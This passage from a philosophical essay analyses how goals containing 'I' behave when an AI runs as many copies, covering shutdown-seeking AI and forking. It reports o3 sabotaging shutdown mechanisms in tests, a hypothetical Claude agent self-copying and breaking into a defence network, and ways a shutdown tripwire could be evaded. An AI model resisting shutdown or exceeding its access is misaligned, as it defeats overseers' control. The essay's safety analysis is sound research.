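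On the *de re* account, a person self-ascribes a property by believing that a particular person has it, where that person is in fact the believer. Similarly, A would want to have the credit if A wants A to have it. This is neat, but it implies that everyone knows who they are. For A, believing that one is A would be believing that A is A, which is necessarily true. The account is therefore a poor fit for a newly started copy that does not yet know its number.

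The *de dicto* account, which Caie and Ninan prefer, adds new propositions. Each individual has a first-personal way of thinking of someone, written I_A for A and I_B for B. In fact I_A picks out A, but in some other worlds it picks out B. A self-ascribes a property by believing that whoever I_A picks out has it. No two of these ways of thinking pick out the same individual in the same world, so with two instances, either I_A picks out A and I_B picks out B, or they are swapped. Each of these two arrangements is compatible with w1 and with w2, which makes four worlds.

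Caie and Ninan discuss only belief and knowledge, but we can extend the account to the goal "that I get it":

| World | Who gets the credit | I_A picks out | I_B picks out | A's goal | B's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1, not swapped | A | A | B | 1 | 0 |
| w1, swapped | A | B | A | 0 | 1 |
| w2, not swapped | B | A | B | 0 | 1 |
| w2, swapped | B | B | A | 1 | 0 |

Each instance now has a proposition as its goal, and it can have this goal without knowing which instance it is. B's proposition is the negation of A's, so the contents of their goals contradict each other. On Lewis's theory, by contrast, both goals have the same content, and we find the conflict only by evaluating that content at each instance.

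The drawback is that identical copies have different goals. Caie and Ninan prove that, on both of their accounts, the strongest properties that two different agents self-ascribe can never overlap. This holds even when the agents are internally identical, whereas Lewis would say that such agents self-ascribe the same property. If propositionalism is right, an engineer with a complete record of an instance's internal state would still need to know which instance it came from to tell which proposition was its goal. She could build each instance so that it comes to have such a goal, but she would again be using a rule that gives different results in different places.

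### The sceptics and a battery controller

In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that agents can act without any special first-person attitudes. A simple machine seems to support this view. Suppose an engineer builds a controller for a warehouse robot, instance 7. Whenever the sentence "instance 7's battery is low" appears in its memory, the controller drives the robot to the charger. The controller has no word for "I" and needs no belief that it is instance 7.

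Millikan can explain why this works. She agrees that each of us has a special way of representing himself or herself, but she thinks it is special because of its connection to action, not because it is indexical. She imagines a postcard from Barcelona that reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome" and is signed by Alvin. The reader knows that "I" refers to the writer and that she is holding the card, but this doesn't tell her how to reach Alvin. Someone can know how an indexical gets its reference without knowing how to act on what it refers to. Millikan calls her own self-representation "@RM" and compares it to a proper name that connects directly with her ability to move her body. "Instance 7" has this role in the controller.

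Now the engineer copies the code to a second robot, instance 8, and the robots share their battery readings. Whenever instance 7's battery runs low, instance 8 drives to the charger too. When instance 8's own battery runs low, it does nothing.

She could fix this by changing 7 to 8 in the second copy, but then the two robots would no longer run the same code, and she would be applying the rule "put this robot's number here" by hand. She could instead have the code read the robot's number from its hardware when it starts. Both robots would then run the same code, including a term that refers to whichever robot is running it. Or she could remove the number and connect each robot's battery sensor to its own motors.

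Millikan denies that a self-name shared by everyone would be indexical for the people who use it. In her sense, a term is indexical only if its user has to consult the context to work out what it refers to, and nobody has to check whose head he is in before thinking about himself. Only God or a mind reader, looking into many heads, would need to do that. Copied code makes such shared self-names common, and whether they are indexical depends on who is using them. Instance 8 never has to ask which robot its self-name refers to, so Millikan is right about the robot. But the term is indexical for the engineer, who sees it in every copy and has to find out where a given copy is running before she knows what the term refers to. The same is true for an instance that reads another's notes.

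Millikan suspects that our intentions usually don't represent the self, since they only guide our own actions. She compares them to the honey bee's dance, which indicates the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun, although no part of the dance stands for the hive or the sun. The robot whose sensor connects directly to its motors likewise has no symbol for itself, but its goal is still centred. If robot 8's battery is low and robot 7's is full, "keep the battery charged" has the value 0 at robot 8 and 1 at robot 7. A designer therefore can't make a goal uncentred merely by removing every symbol for the self from the code.

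Solving Ninan's version of the problem is harder than building a working controller. Suppose both robots believe that instance 7's battery is low, and both want instance 7 to keep running. They agree about the facts and about what should happen, so if contents account for agreement, their beliefs and desires have the same contents. If contents also explain action, we would expect both robots to do the same thing. But instance 7 should drive to the charger, and instance 8 should get out of its way. Ninan says of two hikers, only one of whom is being chased by a bear, that they need not disagree about the situation itself. The same is true of the robots, which differ in who they take themselves to be.

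This problem differs from the familiar puzzle about one thing with two names, because a change of name doesn't solve it. To compare the two, Ninan describes Carl and Diane, who both want to visit Mark Twain's grave. Carl believes that Mark Twain is buried in Elmira, so he goes there. Diane believes only that Samuel Clemens is buried in Elmira, so she may not go. We can solve this puzzle by saying that Diane doesn't share Carl's belief until she thinks of the man buried there as "Mark Twain". But instance 8's belief that the other robot's battery is low gives it no reason to drive itself to the charger, whether it thinks of that robot as "instance 7", "that robot" or "the red robot".

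Ninan also reconstructs a reply from Cappelen and Dever's book. They include the agent in the description of an action, so instance 7 performs *the action that instance 7 goes to the charger*. Instance 8 can't perform this action, so the two robots are not in equal positions and we shouldn't expect them to behave alike. Ninan answers that both robots can also perform the ordinary action of going to the charger, and that the problem returns for this action. His answer seems right for the robots, because "drive to the charger" is the same command in both copies of the code and each robot can obey it.

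The reply works better if the robots share a network on which any of them can send the command "robot 7, go to the charger". Instance 8 can then send robot 7 to the charger just as instance 7 can, and for the same reason. The rule about instance 7's battery becomes harmless in every copy, and it is useful if instance 7 fails to notice its own battery reading. A system that acts only through addressed commands can do much with goals that refer to robots by name. Even so, robot 7's motors must respond only to commands addressed to robot 7, and whoever installed them had to give them that address.

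## Goals that properties cannot express

Properties work better than names or descriptions when a designer wants every copy to have the same goal. But a property has to belong to someone, so it is hard to use one to express a goal about what happens when the instance with that goal isn't running. Nolan argues that even if Lewis's account is adequate for beliefs, it misrepresents many desires.

### Being ended and never being started

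Some people wish they had never been born. On Lewis's account, the content of this wish is the set of possible individuals who don't exist in their own worlds. That set is empty, as it would be if the person wanted something impossible. But a world without that person is possible, so the account gets the wish wrong.

Treating contents as sets of centred worlds also gives the wish never to have existed the same content as a wish for something that really is impossible. In *Careful What You Wish*, Lois Lane wishes that she had never existed. She also tries to imagine a round square, fails, and wishes in frustration that there was one. Both wishes have the empty set as their content. If contents are instead sets of possible worlds, the round-square wish still has the empty set as its content, but the other wish does not, because Lois doesn't exist in some possible worlds.

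Nolan points out that Lewis can represent the desire to stop existing by the set of individuals who don't exist after a certain time. Suppose that at ten o'clock instance A has the goal "that this instance be ended by noon". We evaluate the goal with A at ten o'clock as the centre, and it has the value 1 if A stops by noon. So the property account can express an AI's goal of being shut down. But no centre could give the goal "that this instance had not been started" the value 1, because any instance we mark as the centre has started.

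Lewis might have denied that anyone has such a desire. He thought a state counts as a desire because of its role in causing behaviour, and no action can make it true that the agent never existed. Nolan answers that the wish can still affect what people do. It could explain why someone resents his parents, or why he gives money to a charlatan who claims to have a time machine. How the goal would affect a running instance is less clear. A could advise the operator not to start instances for similar requests, but that would serve a goal about other instances.

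### Preferences about worlds without oneself

Nolan's case against Lewis doesn't depend on such unhappy wishes. He would much rather his parents had lived happily together without children than that someone had kidnapped them and tortured them to death six months before he was conceived. He doesn't exist in either world. Many people also want the Axis to have lost the Second World War, even if that had meant they were never born.

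Lewis has to treat this last desire as the desire to live in a world where the Axis loses, which doesn't rank worlds where the person never lives. He noticed this consequence and accepted it. He compared a saintly crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, to a snob who would like to live in a better part of town, and thought the comparison helped the snob more than it harmed the crusader. Nolan thinks that wanting there to be no suffering is a different sort of desire from wanting not to live in a world with suffering. He calls the second "cosmic squeamishness", and someone could have it without minding suffering in worlds where she never existed.

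Beliefs cause less trouble than desires, because a rational person is arguably certain that she exists. She gives no probability to worlds without her, so a theory of her beliefs can leave them out. Nolan sees no similar reason why she should be indifferent between those worlds. Two people could agree about which worlds they want to live in and still disagree about whether an Axis victory would be worse than an Axis defeat in a world without them. Turner thinks that beliefs cause some trouble too. If a clever argument convinces a philosopher that he doesn't exist, his belief is false, but it is true of the worlds where he doesn't exist, and it is difficult to capture this with a property account.

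### Choosing which instances to start

Suppose that an operator has one task, and that a launcher decides which instances to start. The launcher is an ordinary program and not an instance of the model. There are three possible worlds:

- v1: A runs and does the task.
- v2: A never runs, and B does the task.
- v3: No instance runs, and the task fails.

| Goal | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U(w): the task is done | 1 | 1 | 0 |
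| u(w, A): I am in a world where the task is done | 1 | undefined | undefined |
| U(w): A never runs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u(w, A): I never run | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The pairs (v2, A) and (v3, A) aren't centred worlds, because A doesn't exist in v2 or v3, so their values are undefined. Setting them to zero would mean that A's goal treats v2 and v3 as equally bad, which we have no basis for saying.

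Suppose the launcher can start A on an unreliable machine, with a 60% chance of v1 and a 40% chance of v3, or start B on a more reliable one, with a 90% chance of v2 and a 10% chance of v3. If the launcher's goal is the proposition that the task is done, the expected values are 0.6 and 0.9, so it should start B. If it uses A's centred goal, it can't calculate either expected value. It could ignore the undefined cases and average over the rest, but then starting A would have an expected value of 1, as if the machine never failed, and starting B would have no defined values to average.

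The launcher could try using B's value in v2, since B is also in a world where the task is done. This works for uncentred goals but not for "that I do the task", because u(v2, B) = 1 means that B has what B wants, which is no guide to how A's goal should rank v2. In v3 there is no instance whose value the launcher could use. Lewis could use the value for the world itself, which he counts as one of its own inhabitants. But a world doesn't do tasks, so this too helps only with uncentred goals.

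A defender of Lewis could reply that none of this matters for decisions, because someone making a choice already exists and so exists in every outcome she is choosing between. Nolan grants that Lewis's model is good enough for many purposes, but he thinks we also want to know what people's desires really are, and that knowing this can help us predict their behaviour. Suppose we offer two people a way never to meet anyone poor or uneducated. Nolan has a hunch that someone who merely wants to live in a world without poverty is more likely to accept than someone who wants there to be no poverty.

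In a system of many copies, the defence covers A's own choices once A is running, but not the choices of the launcher or of a lead agent that decides which helpers to start and has instructions to give weight to each helper's goals. Such an agent needs to know how a helper's goal ranks the worlds where that helper never runs.

### Turner's and Feit's repairs

Turner blames the trouble on the natural-seeming assumption that a desire is satisfied in a world if the person with the desire has the desired property *in* that world. This requires the person to exist there. Turner borrows the philosopher Kit Fine's distinction between what is true *in* a world and what is true *at* it. A description is true at a world if it fits that world when judged from outside, even if the description, or the person it is about, doesn't exist there.

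Nolan's character Sadsack wants above all not to exist. Combining Sadsack with the property of non-existence gives the proposition that Sadsack doesn't exist. Turner proposes that Sadsack has the property *at* exactly those worlds where this proposition is true. More generally, he pairs each property with a *propositional function*, which takes an individual and returns a proposition. For "I never run", the function maps A to the proposition that A never runs, which is true at v2 and v3. For "I am in a world where the task is done", it maps every instance to the same proposition, that the task is done, which is true at v2 and false at v3. This gives values to both undefined rows in the table.

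A critic could object that non-existence isn't a property Sadsack could have at a world without him, since having a property is a way for someone to be. Turner accepts this use of the word "property" and instead makes the propositional functions themselves the contents of attitudes. He admits this may be a retreat, though "to higher, firmer ground".

Propositional functions contain more information than sets of centred worlds do. If every instance runs in every world, we can convert one into the other without loss. But in the launcher's case there are only two centred worlds, (v1, A) and (v2, B), so there are only four sets of them. A propositional function gives a yes or no answer for each of two instances at each of three worlds, so there are 64 possible functions. Turner's repair works because it specifies what A's goal implies about v2 and v3, where A doesn't run, and Lewis's sets leave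 this out.

Before a launcher starts anything, there is no process A for such a function to apply to, so the operator also has to reserve a job number for A and decide which processes would count as that job. This is feasible for an outside program.

In *Subjectivity and the Objects of Belief*, Feit (1996) keeps to ordinary properties in answering an objection by Peter Markie, who asked what property Descartes considers when he considers not existing. Feit rejects the property of *possibly* not existing, because Descartes already has it, and someone who wishes not to exist lacks the property he wishes for. He then tries the property of not being identical with Descartes, but everyone else already has it. He settles on *being such that everything is nonidentical with Descartes*, which nobody in the actual world has, though everything has it in worlds without Descartes.

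Applied to A, Feit's property is being such that nothing is A. B has this property in v2, so the set is no longer empty. But Nolan considers and rejects a set of this kind. If a desire for a property is a desire to have it, A would want to be one of the individuals in a world without A, which A could not possibly be. Nolan says that wanting to be the number two, or a poached egg, would also imply wanting to be something one could not possibly be, but wouldn't imply wanting not to exist.

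Feit's property also contains a name, which is a more serious problem for a designer. Copies that wish they had never started would no longer share a content, and a copy that didn't know its own name could have the wish without wanting Feit's property. Replacing the name with "oneself" doesn't help, because nothing can be such that everything is nonidentical with it. Feit's property correctly picks out the worlds that would satisfy Descartes, but it lacks the first-person content that was the main reason for adopting properties.

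### Default values and mixed goals

If a programmer fills the gaps with a number *d*, so that u(w, i) = *d* whenever instance i doesn't run in w, the choice of *d* determines when to start an instance. For the goal "that I do the task", a launcher that follows A's goal should start A if A's chance of doing the task is greater than *d*. Any nonzero chance is enough if *d* = 0, but if *d* = 1, starting A is no better than not starting it even when A is certain to succeed.

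Adding a constant to a utility function also stops being harmless. Suppose A's score is minus the number of minutes it takes to finish. Once running, A scores best by finishing quickly, but if *d* = 0, never running scores even higher. Adding 60 to the score whenever A runs changes none of its choices once it is running, but finishing in less than an hour now scores higher than never running. Someone could therefore tune an instance's score without noticing that the changes also affect how many instances it is best to start.

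Handfield (2011), in *Absent Desires*, argues that if value consists in the satisfaction of desires, then, other things being equal, having a satisfied desire is *incommensurate* with not having that desire. Neither is better, and they aren't exactly equal either. If he is right, no value of *d* is correct, and the launcher can't decide whether to start A by consulting the goal that A would have. It would have to rely on something else, such as what the operator wants.

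Even if we accept a default, one number is not enough for selfless goals. A is absent from both v2 and v3, so both would get the value *d*, but an instance that cares about the task should prefer v2. We could let the default vary from world to world, but a default that depends only on the world is an uncentred goal U(w). So it seems simpler to keep propositions alongside properties from the start, and give each instance a goal with two parts:

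- if i runs in w, the total value is U(w) + u(w, i);
- if i doesn't run in w, the total value is U(w).

Suppose the task is worth 10 in U, and receiving a credit is worth 1 to an instance in u. The operator gives the credit to whichever instance does the task. For A, v1 is worth 11, v2 is worth 10 and v3 is worth 0. Starting A on the unreliable machine has an expected value of 6.6 and starting B on the better one has an expected value of 9, so A's goal now favours starting B, even though A would like the credit.

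A mixed theory can therefore express the ordinary selfless desires that Nolan describes. It still sets a default of zero for the self-regarding part, so the designer has to think about what zero means there. It also can't express the goal "that I had not been started", because the proposition that A never runs isn't a goal that all copies share, and nothing can have the property of never running. We still need Turner's propositional functions, or something like them, for that.

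### Goals about two instances at once

Other goals concern two or more particular instances. Suppose A has started a helper, H, and has the goal "that my helper outlast me". With one centre, we can write this as the set of centred worlds (w, x) in which the instance that x started stops after x. We can write "that we two finish together" in the same way.

If A and H each count as the other's partner, the goal "that we two finish together" is met for both or for neither, so they can cooperate. The goal "that my helper outlast me" puts them in conflict if each counts the other as its helper, because only the one that stops first achieves its goal. Each therefore has a reason to stop before the other.

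A single centre is enough for these goals as long as A thinks of H only as "the instance I started". *Counterfactual attitudes and multi-centered worlds* (Ninan, 2012) gives a case where a single centre is not enough. Ralph knows of a stranger, Ortcutt, only from seeing him sneak around on the waterfront. Ralph can easily imagine that he never saw this man there. But if he picks out Ortcutt in that thought as "the man I see sneaking around on the waterfront", he has to imagine not seeing the man he sees, and no centred world fits that.

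A has the same difficulty if it wishes that B had started H, perhaps because H uses A's budget. If A describes H as "the instance I started", its wish can't come true, because no world contains an instance that A both started and didn't start. A description can also make a goal too easy to satisfy. The goal "that the instance I started finishes" is satisfied in a possible world where A starts a different instance that finishes, even if H fails. If A cares about H in particular, this isn't what it wants.

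Using H's name instead solves these problems but creates another. Suppose that A also gets messages from a "reviewer" and doesn't realise that the reviewer is H. A wants the process it started to keep running and wants the reviewer to stop. If both parts of the goal refer to H by name, A wants H both to keep running and to stop, which is impossible even though A's reasoning contains no contradiction. Ninan combines the two difficulties in an example where Ralph imagines that the man on the waterfront and Ortcutt are two different people, that he never saw the first, and that the second never had the name "Ortcutt". Referring to the men by name makes the first part of what Ralph imagines impossible, and referring to them by description makes the rest impossible.

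Ninan's solution is to mark more than one individual in a world. An ordinary centred world already lets us choose anyone at all to represent the person whose attitude it is, without requiring that individual to fit a description. That is why a tall philosopher can imagine being a short dentist. Ninan extends this freedom to the other people we think about. He lists each individual that an agent can think about together with the relation through which the agent knows of it. For A, the list would include:

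- (A, identity), for A itself;
- (H, the instance I started);
- (H, the reviewer).

A *tagging function* f assigns an individual in the possible world to each pair on the list. A *multi-centred world* consists of a possible world, a time and a tagging function. The function can assign different individuals to the two pairs that contain H, so A's confused wishes about the helper and the reviewer make sense. A's representative needn't have started the helper's representative, so A can wish that B had started the helper. "That my helper outlast me" is the set of multi-centred worlds where the representative of (H, the instance I started) stops later than the representative of (A, identity).

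Schwarz, in *Ninan on imagination and multi-centred worlds*, calls Ninan's problem for single centres an "alleged problem". Whether the problem arises depends on how we analyse attitudes towards particular other people. Ninan keeps the usual analysis for belief and changes it only for attitudes such as imagining and wishing, so one centre could be enough for an instance that only needs beliefs about its helper.

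Multi-centred worlds also cause a problem when two copies need to share a goal, because each copy's list includes a pair, (A, identity) or (B, identity), that the other's lacks. According to *Careful What You Wish*, Ninan replies that two agents can still share contents about a third individual whom they know in the same way. His reply doesn't cover the goal "that my helper outlast me" when a designer installs it in both A and B. The designer could instead use triples (w, x, y), with x for "me" and y for "my helper", and add a rule for which process each instance assigns to each role. The content is then a relation between two individuals instead of a property of one, and every copy can share it.

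With a second marked individual, the non-existence problem affects choices that a running instance actually faces. Although A can't choose whether it was ever started, it can choose whether to start a helper. If it starts none, no individual fills the role of y, and "that my helper outlast me" has no value. Ninan mentions the possibility of a *null individual* that stands for anyone who is absent, though he considers it ad hoc. *Careful What You Wish* finds that it would at least give non-empty content to Lois's wish never to have existed. But a designer who used it would still have to choose the goal's value when there is no helper. If the value is 0, A has a reason to start a helper, and if it is 1, A can achieve its goal by never starting one.

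## What the word "I" picks out in an AI system

The examples so far have used a running instance as the centre, but a designer could choose something else. The function u(w, i) has no definite values until someone specifies what i can stand for. People rarely face this question about themselves, because one body, one stream of memory and one legal person nearly always go together, but in an AI system they can be separate.

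### Candidates for the centre

*The Artificial Self* (2026), a paper on how AI systems model themselves, lists six things that a person might be talking to when she talks to an AI:

- the weights;
- a character or persona, meaning a pattern of behaviour that need not belong to any one set of weights;
- a single conversation;
- a scaffolded system, which is the model together with its tools, prompts and memory;
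- a lineage of models, such as successive versions of Claude;
- the collective of all instances that run on the same weights at the same time.

Goals need at least two more candidates, one much smaller than these and one that the law defines.

The smallest candidate for "I" is a forward pass, a single run of the network that yields the probabilities for the next token. It ends by itself in a fraction of a second. A forward pass could in principle be the centre of a goal, but the goal "that I finish the report" would then always fail, because no single pass writes a report. A single action, such as one call to a search tool, is nearly as poor a candidate.

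A conversation is a more natural choice, and so is an episode, its counterpart in training. But even a conversation can have more than one ending, since many chat services let the user go back to an earlier message and continue differently.

If a process saves notes and a new process loads them, "I" might refer to the whole chain. An instance could then truthfully report "I promised the customer a refund on Monday", even though the process that made the promise stopped that night. "I" might also refer to a persona, which can last longer still because a developer can replace the weights and keep the name and manner. One set of weights can also play several personas, so neither the persona nor the weights include the other. Another possible referent is a legal or organisational unit, which can combine models from different companies, as when a firm runs its purchasing through a team of them.

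Writers on AI identity sometimes call the difficulty of counting such systems the Pando problem, after an aspen grove in Utah whose thousands of trunks grow from one root system. Counting trunks and counting organisms give different totals, and both are correct. But unlike the roots, which can carry water from one trunk to another, a model's weights carry nothing from one conversation to the next, so the comparison makes a model look more unified than it is.

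### The goal of being shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Designers get useful work from such an AI by putting an obstacle between it and shutdown, which they remove once it has done enough. In one example, the shutdown button sits in a safe with a cryptographic lock. If the AI learns to hack, it will open the safe and shut itself down instead of using its new ability against people, so the goal works as a tripwire.

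Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining shutdown by computation, so that the AI aims to make its compute usage fall below a threshold. The goal is attractive partly because it seems easy to state, but "its", like "I", could refer to different things when the AI runs as many copies.

| What "I" picks out | "That I be shut down" holds when | What may go on running |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | the pass ends, a moment later | everything else |
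| One conversation | that conversation stops for good | all the other conversations |
| An instance with its memory | no process will load that memory again | other instances of the same weights |
| All instances of the weights | the last copy stops, on every machine | other models, including successors |
| A persona | no model plays the character any more | the same weights under another persona |
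| A legal unit | its legal existence ends | possibly every process |

Even in a single conversation, a carelessly defined threshold would count the AI as shut down after every message, because the conversation uses almost no compute while the user reads the reply and thinks about what to write next. Goldstein and Robinson distinguish temporary from permanent shutdown, and they prefer the permanent kind for another reason. An AI that wanted only to be off for a while might first set up defences against being disabled for good.

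Suppose a hundred copies are running and one works out how to open the safe. If "I" means one conversation, that copy stops, and the tripwire has worked for one copy. The other ninety-nine have the same weights, so they may well be able to open it too. Each also has the goal of stopping, but needs a button that works on its own process. If the only button stops just the first copy to press it, the rest still have a reason to look for another way to stop.

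If "I" means all the copies, whoever opens the safe has to stop all hundred. This looks better for the operator, but it weakens one of Goldstein and Robinson's main arguments, which concerns a worry they call *entrenchment*. An AI that has made a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it keeps checking or making more, using up resources that people need. They think a shutdown goal mostly avoids this, because an AI that has shut down can't keep checking, and an AI that is still thinking can't mistakenly believe that it has already shut down.

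Both reasons are good when the centre is a single process. But an instance can't tell by introspection whether another copy is running in a different data centre, or on the laptop of a stranger who obtained the weights. Before it stops itself, it has a reason to look for other copies, and no search would make it certain that it had found them all. In a footnote, Goldstein and Robinson credit a reviewer with the example of an AI that might try to destroy the whole world because it believed it was identical with all its copies, or with similar versions of itself. They treat this as a dangerous philosophical view that an AI might come to hold, but a designer could also bring it about by leaving "I" undefined.

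### Widening the centre

A goal about all the copies no longer divides them. To see why, let g(i) be the group that instance i belongs to, and let v(w, G) be the value of world w for group G. If "I" means the group, each instance's utility is

u(w, i) = v(w, g(i)).

If A and B belong to the same group, then g(A) = g(B), so u(w, A) = u(w, B) in every world. The goal therefore passes the constancy test for those two instances and creates no conflict between them. It is uncentred with respect to the members of the group.

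A goal that does not distinguish between copies of a model may still be centred with respect to everyone else. Suppose A and B are instances of one model, C is an instance of another, and only one of the three can get the credit for a task. If "I" means "the instances of my weights", the goal "that I get the credit" has the value 1 for both A and B if either of them gets it, and 0 for both if C does. For C the values are reversed. This reading of "I" removes the conflict between A and B but creates one between the two models.

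If "I" covers more than one process, the designer also has to decide what it takes for the group to have a property. A group gets the credit if *some* member gets it, but it has shut down only if *every* member has stopped. "That I stay within budget" could mean that each member stays within its own budget or that the members' total spending stays below a limit.

Whether a wider centre is safer depends on the goal. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) consider an AI that wants to avoid being shut down. If all instances of Claude Opus 4.5 share their goals, ending one conversation is no loss to them, because others will continue. If each conversation has its own goals, that instance would resist having its conversation ended. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, partly because models sometimes try to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues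 point out that this can reassure a model only if what Anthropic preserves shares the model's goals. An instance that cares about its own conversation gains nothing from stored weights.

Widening the centre makes it easier to end a single conversation with an AI that wants to keep going, but may make it harder to retire the model. If the AI wants to stop, the wider centre turns a harmless aim into one that concerns every machine where a copy might be running.

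### Forking in the middle of a task

Suppose instance A is writing a report and has the goal "that I finish". Halfway through, the operator copies its whole state, and two processes, A1 and A2, carry on from the same point. Both remember starting the report. Which of them has to finish for A's goal to be met?

There are at least four answers. We could say that A's goal is met if either process finishes, or only if both do. We could say that neither process is A, because A ended at the fork. Or we could use the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of the closest continuer, on which A continues as whichever later candidate follows from it most closely, provided that no other candidate is equally close.

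These answers imply different choices for an instance that can decide whether to fork. Suppose A has an 80% chance of finishing if it doesn't fork, and A1 and A2 each have an independent 80% chance if it does.

| Rule for "I" after a fork | Chance that A's goal holds | Should A fork? |
|---|---|---|
| Either process counts | 0.96 | yes |
| Both must finish | 0.64 | no |
| Closest continuer, with A1 closer | 0.80 | makes no difference |
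| Neither process is A | 0 | no |

In the third row, we assume that A1 is closer to A, perhaps because the copying lost some of A2's context. If the copying was perfect, the two are tied, and on Nozick's account neither continues A. The chance of success then falls from 0.80 to zero, so A would have a reason to spoil one of the copies slightly. That seems a strange incentive to give an agent whose only task is to write a report. We could break the tie by picking the process that stayed on the original machine, but this is a poor guide because conversations can move between machines.

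For most tasks "either" is the sensible rule, since the customer wants one report. But the rule has to hold after the fork as well as before it. If A1 and A2 each take "I" to mean the process that is now running, A2 will go on writing after A1 has finished, and the customer will pay for two reports. The designer can prevent this by making the centre the whole tree of processes that descend from A. By the argument of the previous section, the goal is then uncentred with respect to the branches, and A2 can stop when A1 is done. (How an agent should choose before and after copying is a later section's subject.)

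The same rule works badly for shutdown. An AI that counts either branch as itself could fork, end one branch and regard the goal "that I be shut down" as achieved, while the other branch kept working with its dangerous abilities. The "neither" rule is worse. Goldstein and Robinson mention that an AI might view splitting in two as a kind of death. If it also wanted to be shut down, it could achieve that goal by copying itself, leaving the operator with two processes instead of one. Only the "both" rule gives a working tripwire for this goal, and it again raises the problem of finding every copy.

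### Whether the framing changes what a model does

These arguments concern how goals *should* be evaluated, and such distinctions might not affect how a language model behaves. *The Artificial Self* claims, however, that telling an AI to adopt a different coherent scale of identity can change how it acts as much as giving it different goals.

This is plausible in some situations. When B could hand A a credit that would otherwise expire, the goal "that I get it" gives B no reason to do so if "I" means only B, but a good reason if "I" means all the copies. Changing the boundary here has as much effect as replacing a selfish goal with an impartial one. But if B is the only instance running and no other will ever start, most of the boundaries lead to the same action. The size of the effect therefore depends on which situations the experimenters choose and how much the goals they compare differ.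 Such a finding shows that framing can matter a great deal, but it doesn't establish how much identity matters relative to goals in general.

More detailed numbers are available on a different question, which is how models *rate* identities. *Models differ in identity propensities*, a follow-up post by the same team, describes two experiments. In the first, the researchers gave each of 15 models from six companies a system prompt that described what the model was. They then told the model that they might switch it to another identity, and asked it to rate seven descriptions, in random order and without their names, giving its reasons first. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, as well as some much older ones. Each combination had ten trials. These are the mean ratings on a scale from −2 to +2, leaving out each model's rating of the identity it already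 had:

| Identity in the prompt | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The weights | +0.59 |
| The weights, in completely different wording | +0.58 |
| A character | +0.58 |
| A professional role, with little about identity | −0.02 |
| Membership of a research programme across companies | −0.81 |
| A list of rules for behaviour and formatting | −0.96 |
| The weights, with contradictions added | −1.72 |

The two versions of the weights prompt scored almost the same, so the models were responding to more than the wording. They also detected the contradictions, for example when a prompt described every instance as both fully the model and a completely separate entity.

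In the second experiment, which is closer to the designer's problem, 13 of the models received either one of six identities (the conversation instance, the weights, the collective, the lineage, the character or the scaffolded system) or a minimal prompt that only named the model and called it an AI assistant. On a scale from 1 to 5, models rated their assigned identity between 4.49 and 4.96 on average, and they chose it as their favourite in 75% to 96% of trials. Models with the minimal prompt preferred to switch 84% of the time, and for 11 of the 13 the most attractive alternative was the character. Grok had the clearest preferences, rating the character 4.82 and the conversation instance 1.18 when it started from the minimal prompt.

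A designer who writes a paragraph about what "I" means can expect most models to endorse it. But GPT-5.2 never chose the collective as its favourite identity, even when its prompt assigned it that one. The older GPT-4o rated the collective higher than any other model did. The researchers suspect that OpenAI trained later models to avoid the "spiral" personas that had spread between users' conversations, and that this training made the models rate collective identities lower as a side effect.

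That guess is also a reason not to take the ratings at face value, since a model's statements about its identity may only echo the text it was trained on. The post warns that developers' guidelines encourage certain ways of talking about oneself, and that training most strongly affects a single forced choice like this one. *The Artificial Self* mentions clear cases of echoing, in which models from other companies claimed to be ChatGPT and models referred to physical actions they could not have taken. The experiment may have added to the effect, because the researchers told each model that the system prompt defined its current identity, and a model that follows instructions would tend to endorse that identity.

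A high rating also doesn't show that an identity makes sense. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* repeated the exercise with deliberately contradictory versions of the six boundaries and found that these identities can be stable too. If models also keep to an incoherent "I", we can learn less from the fact that they keep to a coherent one.

A model's behaviour is better evidence than the statements it endorses, and shutdown tests provide a little behavioural evidence. Arbel and colleagues discuss an experiment from July 2025 in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models tasks and warned them of a coming shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. It resisted less when it was told to allow "the machine" to be shut down rather than to "allow yourself to be shut down", but the other models showed no such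 effect. When the prompt added that the computer held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again, resistance rose in every model that had already resisted.

Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend a self-interested concern to their copies. This is possible, but the added sentence combined two claims, that the model had no other copies and that it would never run again. The second claim might evoke stories about AIs fighting for their lives, whatever "I" refers to in the model. A better test would compare a model that has many copies elsewhere with one that has none, after telling both that this conversation is about to end for good.

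### Counting agents by their goals

Arbel and colleagues consider how the law should identify AI systems. In their opening story, set in 2030, a Claude agent trying to speed up a home internet connection makes seventeen copies of itself, consults models from other companies, and gains unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. The paper distinguishes two problems of identity. *Thin* identity connects each action to a human who can be held responsible for it. *Thick* identity divides the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty can deter the unit that did the harm.

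Arbel and colleagues illustrate thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. Whichever twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, punishing one of them won't deter them either, and the law has to treat the pair as a single agent. On this view, the boundaries between agents should follow their goals. A collection of processes only has to behave as though it were pursuing something coherent to count as an agent, so bodies and consciousness don't matter.

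Counting agents by their goals works well for uncentred goals but is circular for centred ones. Suppose that A and B both have the goal "that I get the credit". If "I" means the instance, their goals conflict and they are two agents, but if it means all the copies, they share a goal and are one. So we need to know what "I" means before we can use their goals to count them, and we were counting them to find out what "I" means.

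An observer could avoid the circularity by watching what the instances do, for example by checking whether B will give up a credit so that A can have one. But Arbel and colleagues concede that behaviour can mislead, since two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals. A designer also can't observe the behaviour of a system that hasn't been built yet.

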